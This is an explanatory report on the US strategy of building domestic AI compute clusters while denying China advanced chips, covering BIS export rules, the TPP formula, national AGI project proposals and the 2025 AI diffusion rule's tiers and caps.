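# Building AI Clusters at Home While Denying Rivals Advanced Chips

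## What the two halves of the strategy are

The United States wants to build very large AI computing clusters on its own soil and to keep advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, away from rivals, above all China. A cluster is a large number of chips linked so that they can work on one job. Building clusters at home takes land, electricity, permits, money and factories. The government blocks exports mainly by refusing export licenses. Compute is the processing power that trains and runs AI models, and both policies are meant to raise the compute ratio, which is American compute divided by whatever compute a rival can buy, make or rent.

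*Global Compute and National Security* (Egan 2025), a report for the think tank Center for a New American Security, gives the usual reason for targeting compute, which is that chips are much easier to control than know-how. Chips are physical objects from a narrow, specialized supply chain, whereas know-how spreads through conversations and through models trained on the outputs of other models. Egan also writes that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of AI capability about every eight months. This limits what controls can achieve, because a rival with fewer chips may still reach today's level later.

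### From design to a powered cluster

Nvidia, the Californian company whose chips dominate the AI market, runs no chip factories. Its engineers design processors such as the H100, a data-center chip from 2022, using specialized software that comes mostly from American firms. A government can intervene at the design stage by requiring a license to export the software or the technical knowledge behind a design.

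The design then goes to TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, which etches it into silicon. According to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), TSMC makes the H100, its successor the H200 and the newer Blackwell chips on the same 4-nanometer process. The US government does not govern factories in Taiwan, but it has claimed authority over what TSMC makes there with American technology, and it has paid TSMC to build factories in Arizona.

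TSMC in turn depends on its toolmakers. ASML, in the Netherlands, builds the lithography machines that project circuit patterns onto silicon, and no other company sells the most advanced kind. Tokyo Electron, in Japan, makes equipment that coats, develops and etches the wafers. American firms supply equipment for other steps. A country that cannot buy these tools struggles to make advanced chips, so restricting tools has a longer-lasting effect than restricting chips. Restricting tools also requires the cooperation of the Dutch and Japanese governments, which run their own export controls.

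AI processors need memory close by. They use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips. Only SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make it in large volumes. The H200 uses the same processor as the H100 but has six stacks of a better type of HBM instead of five. Advanced packaging then joins the memory and processor into one unit. If fabrication, memory or packaging capacity runs short, each chip made for one customer means one fewer for another.

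Finished chips go into servers, which go into data centers. Hyperscalers, the few companies, mostly American, that run the biggest cloud services, own many of the largest data centers. Electricity becomes the constraint at this stage. Nvidia rates a single H100 at up to 700 watts. By IFP's count, Colossus, the cluster of Elon Musk's company xAI, held 150,000 H100s and 80,000 newer chips in June 2025. The H100s alone could draw 105 megawatts, before cooling. A government has the most ways to act at this last stage, because it can block the chips' export, speed up or delay construction of the data center and its power supply, and restrict who rents the chips over a network (remote access).

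### The domestic half

Plans for the AI buildout are now commonly measured in gigawatts. IFP (2025), responding to a White House request for ideas for an AI Action Plan, proposed "Special Compute Zones" where companies could quickly build clusters of at least 5 gigawatts. That would run about seven million H100s if all the power went to the chips, though in practice some always goes to other uses.

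IFP's proposal gives a fair picture of what the domestic half involves. It suggested building on federal property, where local authorities have less say, and at retired coal plants and nuclear sites, which already have heavy electrical equipment. IFP wanted agencies to exempt low-impact work from environmental review and to use emergency and national security provisions for the rest. For power, the longest item, it proposed federal financing for new kinds of power plant and use of the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government put some orders ahead of others, to get gas turbines and transformers to AI sites first. Private companies would pay for most of the computing equipment.

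IFP's condition for the help was that builders protect their sites against hackers working for foreign governments, since a model that a rival can steal is worth much less to the country that paid for the cluster. IFP argued that companies racing one another underinvest in security because whoever spends heavily on it risks falling behind.

The domestic half also includes chip factories. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion in subsidies for chip manufacturing in the United States, including at TSMC's Arizona plants. Egan notes that slow permitting and scarce energy hamper chip factories as well as data centers. Even with the subsidies, an American cluster runs largely on imported parts, such as processors from Taiwan and memory from South Korea. The buildout therefore needs the goodwill of some of the same countries that the United States asks to forgo sales as part of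 export denial.

### The denial half

An export license is government permission to ship a controlled item. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, decides on applications under a published review policy. BIS normally grants a license under a presumption of approval and refuses one under a presumption of denial. Case-by-case review leaves the outcome open. The review policy matters as much as the list of controlled items, because BIS can use it to allow or block sales to a market without changing the list. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, though exporters still needed a license.

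On October 7, 2022, BIS issued the first broad controls on China in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). Exporters needed a license to send China high-performance chips, computers containing them, or certain chipmaking tools, and most applications faced a presumption of denial. BIS would instead judge applications case by case when the manufacturing equipment was for factories in China owned by American or allied companies. Americans also needed a license to help plants in China make the most advanced chips, even if no American goods were involved. BIS expected the chip controls to add about 1,600 license applications a year.

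TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, so a rule about shipments from American ports would have missed most of them. The foreign direct product rule closes that gap by extending US export controls to goods that foreign companies make with American technology. The version BIS wrote for advanced computing in 2022 has two tests. First, the chip must be powerful enough to fall under the controls, and either the chip or the major equipment in the plant that made it must be the "direct product" of specified American technology or software. Second, the seller must know that the chip is going to China or into a computer bound for China. For example, if a Chinese company designs a powerful AI chip and orders it from TSMC, TSMC needs a license from BIS to deliver it because American tools and software went into making it. This is true even if no American firm takes part in the sale and the chip never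 passes through the United States. BIS has since widened the second test to cover destinations worldwide, though whether a sale needs a license still depends on the chip, the country and the buyer.

How powerful is too powerful? BIS answers with a measure called total processing performance, or TPP, which it set out in its October 2023 chip rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023):

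TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the highest number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second, that the chip can in theory perform. The formula multiplies this by 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. A chip can usually perform twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so multiplying by the bit length keeps a manufacturer's choice of format from raising or lowering the total. If formats still give different totals, the highest one counts.

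Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers for the H100. That figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips zeros in the data. A footnote in Nvidia's datasheet puts performance without sparsity at half that, or 1,979, and BIS counts only this lower figure. It already includes the factor of 2, so multiplying by the bit length gives 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The 16-bit figures give the same total.

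BIS set the main threshold at a TPP of 4,800, less than a third of the H100's score. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 also falls under the strictest controls if its performance density, TPP divided by the area of the processor in square millimeters, is 5.92 or more. This second test was meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips into the equivalent of one restricted chip, according to *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. BIS also dropped a 2022 test of how fast a chip exchanges data with others, the National Law Review (2023) reported. To stay within that test's limit, Nvidia had sold China the A800 and H800, versions of its best chips with slower connections.

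In October 2023, BIS extended the chip license requirement to several dozen more countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but adopted a presumption of approval for most of them. The presumption of denial covered Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, of which the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2023) counted 22, including China. It also applied to those countries' companies abroad, so a firm headquartered in China needs a license for its data center in Malaysia just as it would for one in Shanghai. BIS repeated this in May 2026 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). A companion rule in the October 2023 package, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), extended controls to more chipmaking tools.

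TPP doesn't account for memory. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 and so practically the same TPP, but its better memory makes it the stronger chip for running finished models, work in which the processor is often idle until data arrives. In December 2024, BIS added controls on HBM itself in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The rest of that package concerned China's ability to make its own chips. *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, lists 24 more types of chipmaking tools, three types of software and 140 additions to the Entity List, the register of organizations that need special licenses. New foreign direct product rules covered tools from other countries, including tools whose only American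 connection is a chip inside them that nobody could have made without American technology. BIS justified the new controls partly by China's response to the earlier ones, which was to fund research, more factories and its own toolmakers.

The AI diffusion rule of January 2025 would have required a license to export AI chips to nearly the whole world. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, BIS issued a rule in November 2026 that removed most of the diffusion rule but kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule. It also required a license, for the first time, for chips in data centers that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies.

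### How one half could affect the other

These rules don't guarantee that the buildout and export denial help each other. There are at least six ways one could strengthen or weaken the other, and this report will test them against cases ranging from the plans for a national AGI project to the rule on rented chips.

- A chip refused to a rival can go to an American buyer. IFP argues that when supply is tight, H200s for China directly displace Blackwells for the United States and its allies, since both use much of the same memory, fabrication and packaging capacity.
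- Both halves move the compute ratio, the buildout by raising American compute and denial by holding down the rival's.
- Lost sales cut chipmakers' revenue, and with it the money they can put into the next generation of chips, on which American clusters also depend.
- A rival can retaliate against materials that the buildout needs. In December 2024, one day after BIS announced its package, China banned exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics, to the United States.
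- Power shortages at home can push clusters abroad, where the United States has a harder time guarding them. Egan warns that undemocratic countries with capital, spare energy and flexible rules could end up with more compute than the United States if nobody sets safeguards.
- Restricted buyers may look for other suppliers. A member of Congress passed on one such warning to BIS after the 2022 rule, from a constituent who expected foreign products, Chinese ones included, to fill the gap, and by 2025 Egan found even close allies calling for compute that did not come from the United States.

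## Plans for a national AGI project that combine the two

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that it fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Superintelligence means AI far better than people at nearly all of it. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) took the recommendation as a sign that the idea was gaining influence, though most of Washington still wanted a general technological lead over China rather than a race to AGI.

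A national AGI project needs enormous clusters at home. Its backers also want it to finish well ahead of China, so their plans have to address China's access to chips. Writers outside government have worked out the details, and they disagree about what denying China chips can achieve and whether the domestic clusters would survive long enough to matter.

### Aschenbrenner's trillion-dollar cluster

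Much of the debate goes back to *Situational Awareness* (2024), in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the US government would be running an AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading AI companies to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to spend trillions on chips and power, and a coalition of democracies to form around the effort.

The compute used to train the largest models had grown roughly threefold a year. Aschenbrenner got his numbers by extending this trend to 2030, starting from the cluster that trained GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. He estimated total world spending on AI separately and expected it to double each year. He calls all the figures back-of-the-envelope estimates.

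| Year | Largest training cluster, in H100 equivalents | Its power | Its cost | World AI investment that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,000 | 10 megawatts | $500 million | not given |
| 2024 | 100,000 | 100 megawatts | billions | $150 billion |
| 2026 | 1 million | 1 gigawatt | tens of billions | $500 billion |
| 2028 | 10 million | 10 gigawatts | hundreds of billions | $2 trillion |
| 2030 | 100 million | 100 gigawatts | over $1 trillion | $8 trillion |

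Aschenbrenner thought a cluster costing $100 billion or less would probably be enough for AGI. The trillion-dollar cluster was for superintelligence, or for AGI if that proved harder than he expected.

Aschenbrenner saw electricity as the main obstacle. The 2030 cluster would use more than a fifth of all the power the United States generates, and American generation had barely grown 5 percent in a decade. He proposed using natural gas. The shale fields around Pennsylvania already produced enough to generate almost 150 gigawatts. Fueling a 100-gigawatt cluster would take about 1,200 new wells, which 40 rigs drilling three wells a month each could finish in ten months. The power plants would cost around $100 billion, a tenth of the price of the cluster. Getting enough turbines would be harder than getting the gas. He blamed the remaining delay on permitting, environmental review and the technology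 companies' own climate pledges.

Gulf monarchies were offering a way to avoid all that, with plentiful power and money of their own. Aschenbrenner reported a rumor of a 1-gigawatt cluster in Kuwait with the equivalent of 1.4 million H100s. He wanted such clusters in the United States or in close democratic allies, because physical access makes it easier to steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A ruler could also seize the site once the race became tense, or gain leverage by threatening to, much as oil producers gained leverage over the United States in the 1970s.

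He was less concerned about locating chip factories abroad. He compared making chips abroad to having uranium deposits abroad, and putting the AGI data center abroad to storing the finished bombs there. American chip factories had been slow and expensive to build, so he would rely more on Japan and South Korea for chip factories and save American effort for data centers. This plan gives some allies a profitable role but offers nothing to the Gulf states, which would still have the money and electricity to build data centers with someone else. Since 2025 Washington has instead traded chips to the Gulf states for investment in American data centers.

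#### Why China stays in the race

Aschenbrenner thought China could still compete despite export controls. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could already make chips on a 7-nanometer process, the generation used for Nvidia's A100, which preceded the H100. Huawei's Ascend 910B, which SMIC makes, seemed to give a third to a half of the performance per dollar of an equivalent Nvidia chip.

He argued that China could absorb the higher manufacturing cost. Nvidia's profit margin is so large that manufacturing the processor accounts for less than 5 percent of what it charges for a GPU (the type of chip that does most AI work). GPUs make up 50 to 60 percent of the cost of a data center. If manufacturing cost three times as much, the chip's price would rise by at most 10 percent and the data center's cost by about 6 percent.

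This shows that China could afford the chips, but not that SMIC could make enough of them. Aschenbrenner called that a critical open question, and the compute ratio depends on the number of chips. Less efficient chips also need more electricity for the same work, but China has the advantage in electricity supply, having added about as much generating capacity in ten years as the United States has in total. He wrote that if power limits the largest clusters, China may outbuild the United States.

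That leaves denial a useful but smaller role. Aschenbrenner praised the chip controls as prescient and wondered why they did not cover high-bandwidth memory, which BIS added in December 2024. But he thought that within a few years secret improvements in algorithms would matter more than a cluster 10 or even 100 times larger. In that case, a tenfold American advantage in chips would help little if China could copy the methods. He wanted the AI companies to secure their research first, because he thought China could steal almost anything they had.

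### What Gladstone AI found in American data centers

A year later, *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) examined whether the United States could keep such a project secure. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, of the firm Gladstone AI, spent twelve months interviewing more than 100 people, including AI researchers, data center builders and former intelligence officers. Most of the sources are anonymous, and the authors blacked out many passages, so outsiders cannot check the most alarming claims.

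In November 2024 they toured a working AI data center with former special forces operators. One operator estimated that an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could destroy a key component of the $2 billion site. The site's head of security thought repairs would take six months to a year. Cheap additions to the building could stop the simplest versions of the attack, but nobody had made them.

Most American transformer substations contain Chinese-made components that could give saboteurs a way in. The Taiwanese firm ASPEED makes 70 percent of the world's baseboard management controllers, small chips that monitor a server and keep running when the server is off. An attacker who compromises one gains privileged access to the server. Harris and Harris concluded that a project built from existing supplies could place Chinese sabotage tools inside the country's most sensitive data centers.

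China could slow American data centers without sabotage. It makes many of the generators and transformers they need, and it could deliver them late while supplying its own projects first. Harris and Harris expected lead times to grow with no announcement to explain why. This retaliation would be less visible than China's ban on gallium and germanium exports, and much harder to prove.

Several experts said in interviews that protecting model weights from the best-equipped foreign intelligence services would almost certainly require new buildings. One estimated that even the next level of security down would take 18 months to two years to reach. Chip designs would have to change too. Speed therefore conflicts with security, since China may be able to disable or steal from a cluster that opens quickly with ordinary parts.

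#### Chips made in Arizona and finished in Taiwan

Harris and Harris estimated that TSMC's Arizona factory could make about 11.5 million H100-class chips a year if it made nothing else. At the time it mostly made chips for iPhones. Worldwide, TSMC could package about 11 million a year, and it did almost all of that in Taiwan. The packaging firm Amkor was planning an Arizona plant for 2028, with roughly a tenth of the packaging capacity TSMC expected to have by then. Until such plants open, an invasion of Taiwan could cut off the supply of finished AI chips even if the Arizona factory kept making processors.

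How urgent this is depends on when superintelligence arrives. Harris and Harris wrote that if it was two years away or less, the United States probably already had enough chips to train it. In that case, new chip factories would matter less, but keeping chips from China would still matter a great deal. The factories become more important if superintelligence is further away. So people who agree about China can still disagree about which half of the strategy to fund because they expect AGI at different times.

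#### From blacklists to whitelists

Harris and Harris wanted broader export controls. The Entity List is a blacklist, so a new subsidiary starts out unlisted. They cited a case in which the United States had listed only one of two SMIC factories, though a bridge carried silicon wafers between them. They also criticized the AI diffusion rule for exempting orders of fewer than 1,700 GPUs from its country caps, since Chinese buyers had long used networks of small companies.

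Under a whitelist, suppliers may sell only to approved customers. Harris and Harris would apply this to lithography and optics companies, chip factories and design firms, and would limit their access to "the Chinese and other markets". Some of the companies that would lose sales are European, including ASML and Zeiss, which makes the optics for ASML's machines. Yet Harris and Harris also ask the Dutch, German and Japanese governments to cooperate more closely against spies and saboteurs. They suggest promising allies a share in the benefits of superintelligence to keep their support. ASML would be giving up current revenue in return for a promise about a technology that doesn't exist yet.

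Their order of priorities is to delay China, secure American research, and only then push toward superintelligence. The delay would involve more than export controls, although they redacted most of the details. They put security before speed because faster progress in poorly secured labs could help China at least as much as the United States. In that case, the domestic buildout could raise the compute ratio while making it less valuable.

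### Why one huge cluster makes a good target

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think the Manhattan Project plan would probably end in disaster. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They imagine the government sending chips and researchers to a desert compound to win a "strategic monopoly", meaning enough power to dictate terms to everyone else. Satellites would easily spot the compound, and the three see no reason why China would wait to see whether the project succeeded instead of stopping it first.

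"Superintelligence Strategy" calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Any state that bids for AI dominance can expect rivals to disable its project. Rivals would first spy on the project, then covertly sabotage it, for example by corrupting a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. If that fails, they can openly launch cyberattacks on the data center's power or cooling systems and, as a last resort, bomb it. The threat alone can deter a project if each side knows the other can act.

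Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that if the United States buried the cluster to protect it, construction would take three to five times as long and the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could still bribe staff, hack the machines or attack during construction. Harris and Harris want security good enough to resist a major state, but Hendrycks and colleagues consider that implausible, partly because many leading researchers in American companies are Chinese nationals, and driving them out would damage the companies.

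*Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend solely on the threat of missile strikes and would be dangerously unstable. Securing a national cluster against theft could therefore make war over it more likely. Harris and Harris accept part of this, since they expect the two countries to sabotage each other's projects whether or not Washington creates a national one.

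#### Tracking chips and making them at home

Hendrycks and colleagues still want controls on chips, but their main targets are terrorists and small hostile states. They would treat an advanced chip like enriched uranium. Each sale would need a license naming the chip, the buyer and any planned transfer. Trusted buyers could earn an exemption by reporting every resale or move. Inspectors would check that chips were at their recorded locations, with help from cameras that reveal tampering.

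The chips could do some of the checking. A chip can time signals from several known points to work out its location to within tens or hundreds of kilometers, which is enough to tell which country it is in. It could shut down if it were moved to a prohibited country or stopped receiving regular digital permission to operate. For an allied buyer, this is better than being refused the chips, but it means permanent supervision. A government that worries about depending on the United States may not want a national data center full of chips that stop working when a permission lapses.

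Hendrycks and colleagues argue against selling chips freely to anyone who can pay, including China. Their example of smuggling is a facility in Singapore that reroutes chips to China. But they hope China will guard its own chips against terrorists, and they compare this to the United States helping Russia secure nuclear material after the Soviet collapse. That requires some cooperation with China, the main target of export denial.

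They favor building American chip factories more strongly than Aschenbrenner does. They write that many analysts put the chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan within ten years at more than 10 percent. An invasion would hurt Western AI far more than Chinese AI, because the West depends on Taiwan's factories and China has been investing as much as a whole CHIPS Act in its own every year. Export denial adds to this imbalance, because the fewer Taiwanese chips China can buy, the less it loses if the factories stop.

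*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would worsen existing tensions and make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war. Such a war would cut American clusters off from their main source of new chips. Domestic factories would protect against this loss, but Harris and Harris's packaging figures suggest that the protection won't be complete until 2028 at the earliest.

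### Does a lead buy time for safety?

One argument for a national project should appeal even to people who fear superintelligence more than they fear China. Aschenbrenner, who gives the fullest version, expects AI systems to take over AI research at some point, after which progress would speed up sharply. Keeping control of the systems would then become harder, and there would be less time to work on it. The leading developer may need to stop for, say, six months to test its methods, or move a large share of its compute from improving the AI to making it safe.

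Either choice uses up part of the lead. A developer two years ahead of China can stop for six months, but one only two months ahead will not, because it would expect to lose. The United States could also use a secure lead to offer China a deal, promising not to interfere in its affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of AGI in return for agreement on safety rules. More compute at home and less in China would both help create that lead.

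Harris and Harris agree that a longer lead gives researchers more time to develop methods for controlling AI. But they argue that if the United States gets close to superintelligence without such methods, continuing could do more harm than good.

Large AI companies make the case for denial in similar terms. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", which Katzke and Futerman quote as an example of the statements that give China reason for alarm. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* credits the democracies' substantial lead in compute to innovation and export controls, and urges them not to squander it. Testifying for Anthropic before a Senate committee, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the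 gap. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the controls, since they hold back its Chinese competitors.

#### How much time a compute lead is worth

Aschenbrenner's own growth rates allow a rough estimate. Suppose both countries have equally good algorithms and China's AI efforts grow as fast as America's. Then the time China needs to reach today's American level is:

lead in years = log₁₀(compute ratio) ÷ orders of magnitude gained per year

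He puts growth in effective compute at one order of magnitude a year, half from hardware and half from better algorithms. At that rate, having ten times a rival's compute amounts to a one-year lead. But once AI automates the research, he expects algorithms alone to improve by five or more orders of magnitude in a year. The same advantage would then amount to a lead of about ten weeks, close to the two-month lead that he says leaves no margin for safety.

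The lead could be longer than this if China has not automated its own research by then, or if having a tenth of the compute makes its automated research much slower. It would shrink to almost nothing if China steals the weights. A compute advantage that looks comfortable in ordinary years may give very little extra time in the period when the safety argument most depends on it.

#### Will the leader slow down?

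The argument doesn't show that the leader would use its lead to work on safety. Aschenbrenner himself complained that no AI company had shown much willingness to make serious sacrifices for safety. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials would accept a more than 10 percent risk of losing control if the alternative were falling behind. A government that has just spent a trillion dollars to get ahead may find it especially hard to justify stopping.

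Harris and Harris propose some safeguards: a fixed share of compute and staff for research on control, direct contact between overseers and researchers, and authority to halt development if security or control fails. These are sensible, and the project would need them in place before it came under pressure. Even then, leaders who believed that China was close behind would have to choose to use them.

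#### The trap

Katzke and Futerman, of the research group Convergence Analysis and the University of Oxford, argue against the plan from its own premise. They accept for argument's sake that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, since otherwise there is little reason to race. That advantage would have to be strong enough to overcome even nuclear deterrence. China would therefore see an American project nearing success as a threat to its survival, and might attack data centers or chip factories before the project finished.

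They see three ways for the United States to avoid that danger. China might not understand what superintelligence means, but then it would not be racing to build it. The project might stay secret, but that is unlikely because it needs so much power, construction and equipment. Or China might hold off from attacking because it believed it had a good chance of winning, but then the race would have to be close, which would leave the United States no time to slow down for safety.

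Spying creates a similar dilemma. If China can steal the research, American spending also speeds up the Chinese project, but if it can't, China has more reason to use force. Winning the race would also give a few Americans power that no other institution could resist, which Katzke and Futerman regard as a threat to the democracy the project was supposed to defend.

They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does. In their example, each side gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a country does better by holding back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing alone would score more than 10, and each side would race whatever it expected the other to do.

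So the disagreement is about how leaders value winning alone. Someone who thinks superintelligence is controllable and a Chinese victory intolerable will score it well above 10. Katzke and Futerman score it low because they think the winner faces a serious risk of war, loss of control or the end of its own democracy. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

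Even a country that prefers restraint has to know whether its rival is cheating. Aschenbrenner considers any treaty unstable because a few months of secret work could decide the outcome. Hendrycks and colleagues say a voluntary halt would be ineffective without verification. Katzke and Futerman reply that a superintelligence project would be easier to monitor because it would look quite different from civilian uses of AI. Harris and Harris see some promise in chips that could prove how their owners use them, but expect those to take years to develop.

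#### Does denial harden the race?

Katzke and Futerman distinguish a race to superintelligence from the pursuit of a general technological lead, which they say need not include such a race. Chip controls could be part of either. If Washington denies China chips while building ordinary commercial data centers, China loses business and some military computing. If Washington also announces a project to win permanent dominance, every denial looks like preparation for that project, and China has more reason to build its own chips and prepare sabotage. Aschenbrenner himself warned that the incentives to strike first would be "tremendous".

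However, the case against denying China chips is weaker than the case against the project. China was investing heavily in its own chip industry before these plans appeared, and Harris and Harris doubt that it could push much harder. Fewer chips in China would also mean fewer clusters for inspectors to monitor under a future agreement. Denial can support restraint if China has some reason to believe that the United States will hold back too, but a Manhattan Project is one of the worst ways to give China that reason.

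### How Aschenbrenner's forecasts have fared

Aschenbrenner's estimates of the buildout held up well in 2025. His trend line puts that year's largest cluster at about 316,000 H100 equivalents. IFP's count for xAI's Colossus in June 2025 comes to between 230,000 and 350,000, depending on how one rates its newer chips. His figures also imply roughly $270 billion of investment in 2025. Harris and Harris reported that hyperscalers alone expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure, most of it for AI. Stargate, OpenAI's data center venture, had $100 billion in commitments when it launched that January.

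He was also partly right about gas. In December 2024, officials at the Department of Energy told Harris and Harris that nobody could gather more than 1 gigawatt at one site within the next couple of years. People installing gas turbines told them that 3 to 5 gigawatts was possible, and xAI had already used turbines to open its Memphis site in record time. By April 2025, however, turbines were sold out across the market, and the shortage he had expected to be manageable had become a reason for delay.

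Aschenbrenner thought it plausible that by 2027 models could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. Insiders told Harris and Harris that AI was writing as much as half of their laboratories' code in February 2025, and by late 2026 it was writing most of the code at the leading companies. Writing code is only part of research, so this supports the trend he predicted more than the date.

Chinese models became competitive sooner than Aschenbrenner's description of them as second-tier suggested, and China did not need to steal everything to get there. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which matched OpenAI's o1, then the best OpenAI model available to users, on many important tests. Harris and Harris credit three new techniques with making DeepSeek's earlier V3 model more than ten times as efficient in its use of compute. DeepSeek published the techniques, so American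 companies could use them too. Yet DeepSeek's chief executive named US controls on AI chips as the main limit on Chinese progress. Both facts fit Aschenbrenner's view that algorithms can make up for missing chips, but they support giving chip denial more weight than he did.

Policy has not followed his plan. In January 2026 BIS opened the way for some chip sales to China. The government project hasn't appeared either. In early December 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were still separate, competing companies. About two years then remained in the period he gave for Washington to take over.

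## The AI diffusion rule and the January 2025 infrastructure order

In January 2025, both halves of the strategy became official policy within two days. On January 13, BIS announced the AI diffusion rule, officially the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which set terms for selling advanced AI chips to every country. The next day President Biden, with six days left in office, signed an executive order offering federal land for AI data centers. On January 21, the day after Donald Trump's inauguration, OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank and the software company Oracle announced Stargate at the White House, a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centers over four years.

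The diffusion rule directly linked chip export controls to building AI clusters at home. BIS restricted who could buy chips and also limited how much of their computing power American companies could place abroad.

The rule grew out of a negotiation with the United Arab Emirates. The Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) describes officials' worry that Chinese institutions were renting chips in third countries or building data centers there through shell companies. After the October 2023 controls, the Emirates needed licenses for advanced chips. The Emirati technology company G42 got its Nvidia chips only after months of talks, and in return it sold its stakes in Chinese firms, removed its Huawei equipment and took Microsoft as a partner. The Biden administration liked the result but did not want to repeat the process with every country.

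### Three groups of countries

BIS required a license to send chips above its main performance thresholds "to or within any destination worldwide", then made exceptions that divided the world into three groups, which commentators called tiers. The quotation is from AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy of the regulation in a public archive of AI laws.

The top group was the United States and 18 close allies, including Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Germany and Australia. A company based in one of these countries could buy chips for use in any of them without a license, once it had certified that it would not pass the chips on. BIS left out 19 of NATO's 32 members, including Poland and the Baltic states. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper by Barath Harithas for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, suggests that besides loyalty, the United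 States wanted its partners' export enforcement to match its own.

At the bottom were Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia. They still faced a presumption of denial.

All other countries were in the middle tier, including India, Israel, Switzerland, Malaysia, Brazil and the Gulf states. The exemption depended on where a company was headquartered as well as where the chips were going, so an Indian company building a data center in Tokyo did not get Japan's exemption.

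### Caps and small orders

For each middle-group country, BIS would presume approval until the chips it had licensed since the start of 2025 totaled 790 million TPP. After that it would refuse licenses until it set new allocations for the years after 2027. At 15,832 TPP per H100, the cap comes to about 49,900 H100s. A government could get up to twice that amount by giving Washington assurances about its own controls, but Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) points out that BIS gave no country a way to move up to the top group.

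CSIS estimates that 50,000 H100s cost about $1.25 billion. It also converts the cap into newer Nvidia chips, about 22,000 B200s or 13,200 GB300s, and describes the cap as shrinking over time. That is slightly misleading, since the smaller number of chips would do the same work. The country's computing capacity would shrink only relative to everyone else's. Fifty thousand H100s is half of the largest training cluster in Aschenbrenner's figures for 2024, but less than 2 percent of the one his trend line implies for 2027.

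BIS exempted small orders. Any buyer outside the arms-embargoed group could receive up to 26.9 million TPP of chips in a calendar year without a license:

26,900,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 1,699 H100s

Each buyer could get almost 1,700 H100s a year without counting toward the national cap. At CSIS's price, that is about $42 million worth of chips, enough for most universities and startups. BIS added up shipments from all sellers and treated a parent company and its subsidiaries as one buyer. This method would not catch companies that hid their common owner, a gap that worried Harris and Harris. Ten such companies could collect almost 17,000 H100s a year.

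### Approved companies

Anyone planning a very large data center in a middle-group country needed an alternative to individual licenses, so BIS offered approved companies, which it calls validated end users, a standing authorization.

Universal status was for companies based in the United States or the 18 close allies, and it allowed them to build data centers anywhere outside the arms-embargoed countries. BIS aimed to decide complete applications within 30 days, though it wanted 180 days' notice before chips went to a data center in a new location.

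National status was open to companies from the middle group too, such as G42, but it covered one country at a time and came with a ceiling that rose each quarter:

| Allowance | TPP | Approximate H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer, small orders, per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| One middle-group country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 49,900 |
| The same country with assurances | 1,580 million | 99,800 |
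| One company with national status, end of 2025 | 1,582.5 million | 100,000 |
| The same company, end of 2026 | 4,272.75 million | 269,900 |
| The same company, 2027 | 5,064 million | 319,900 |

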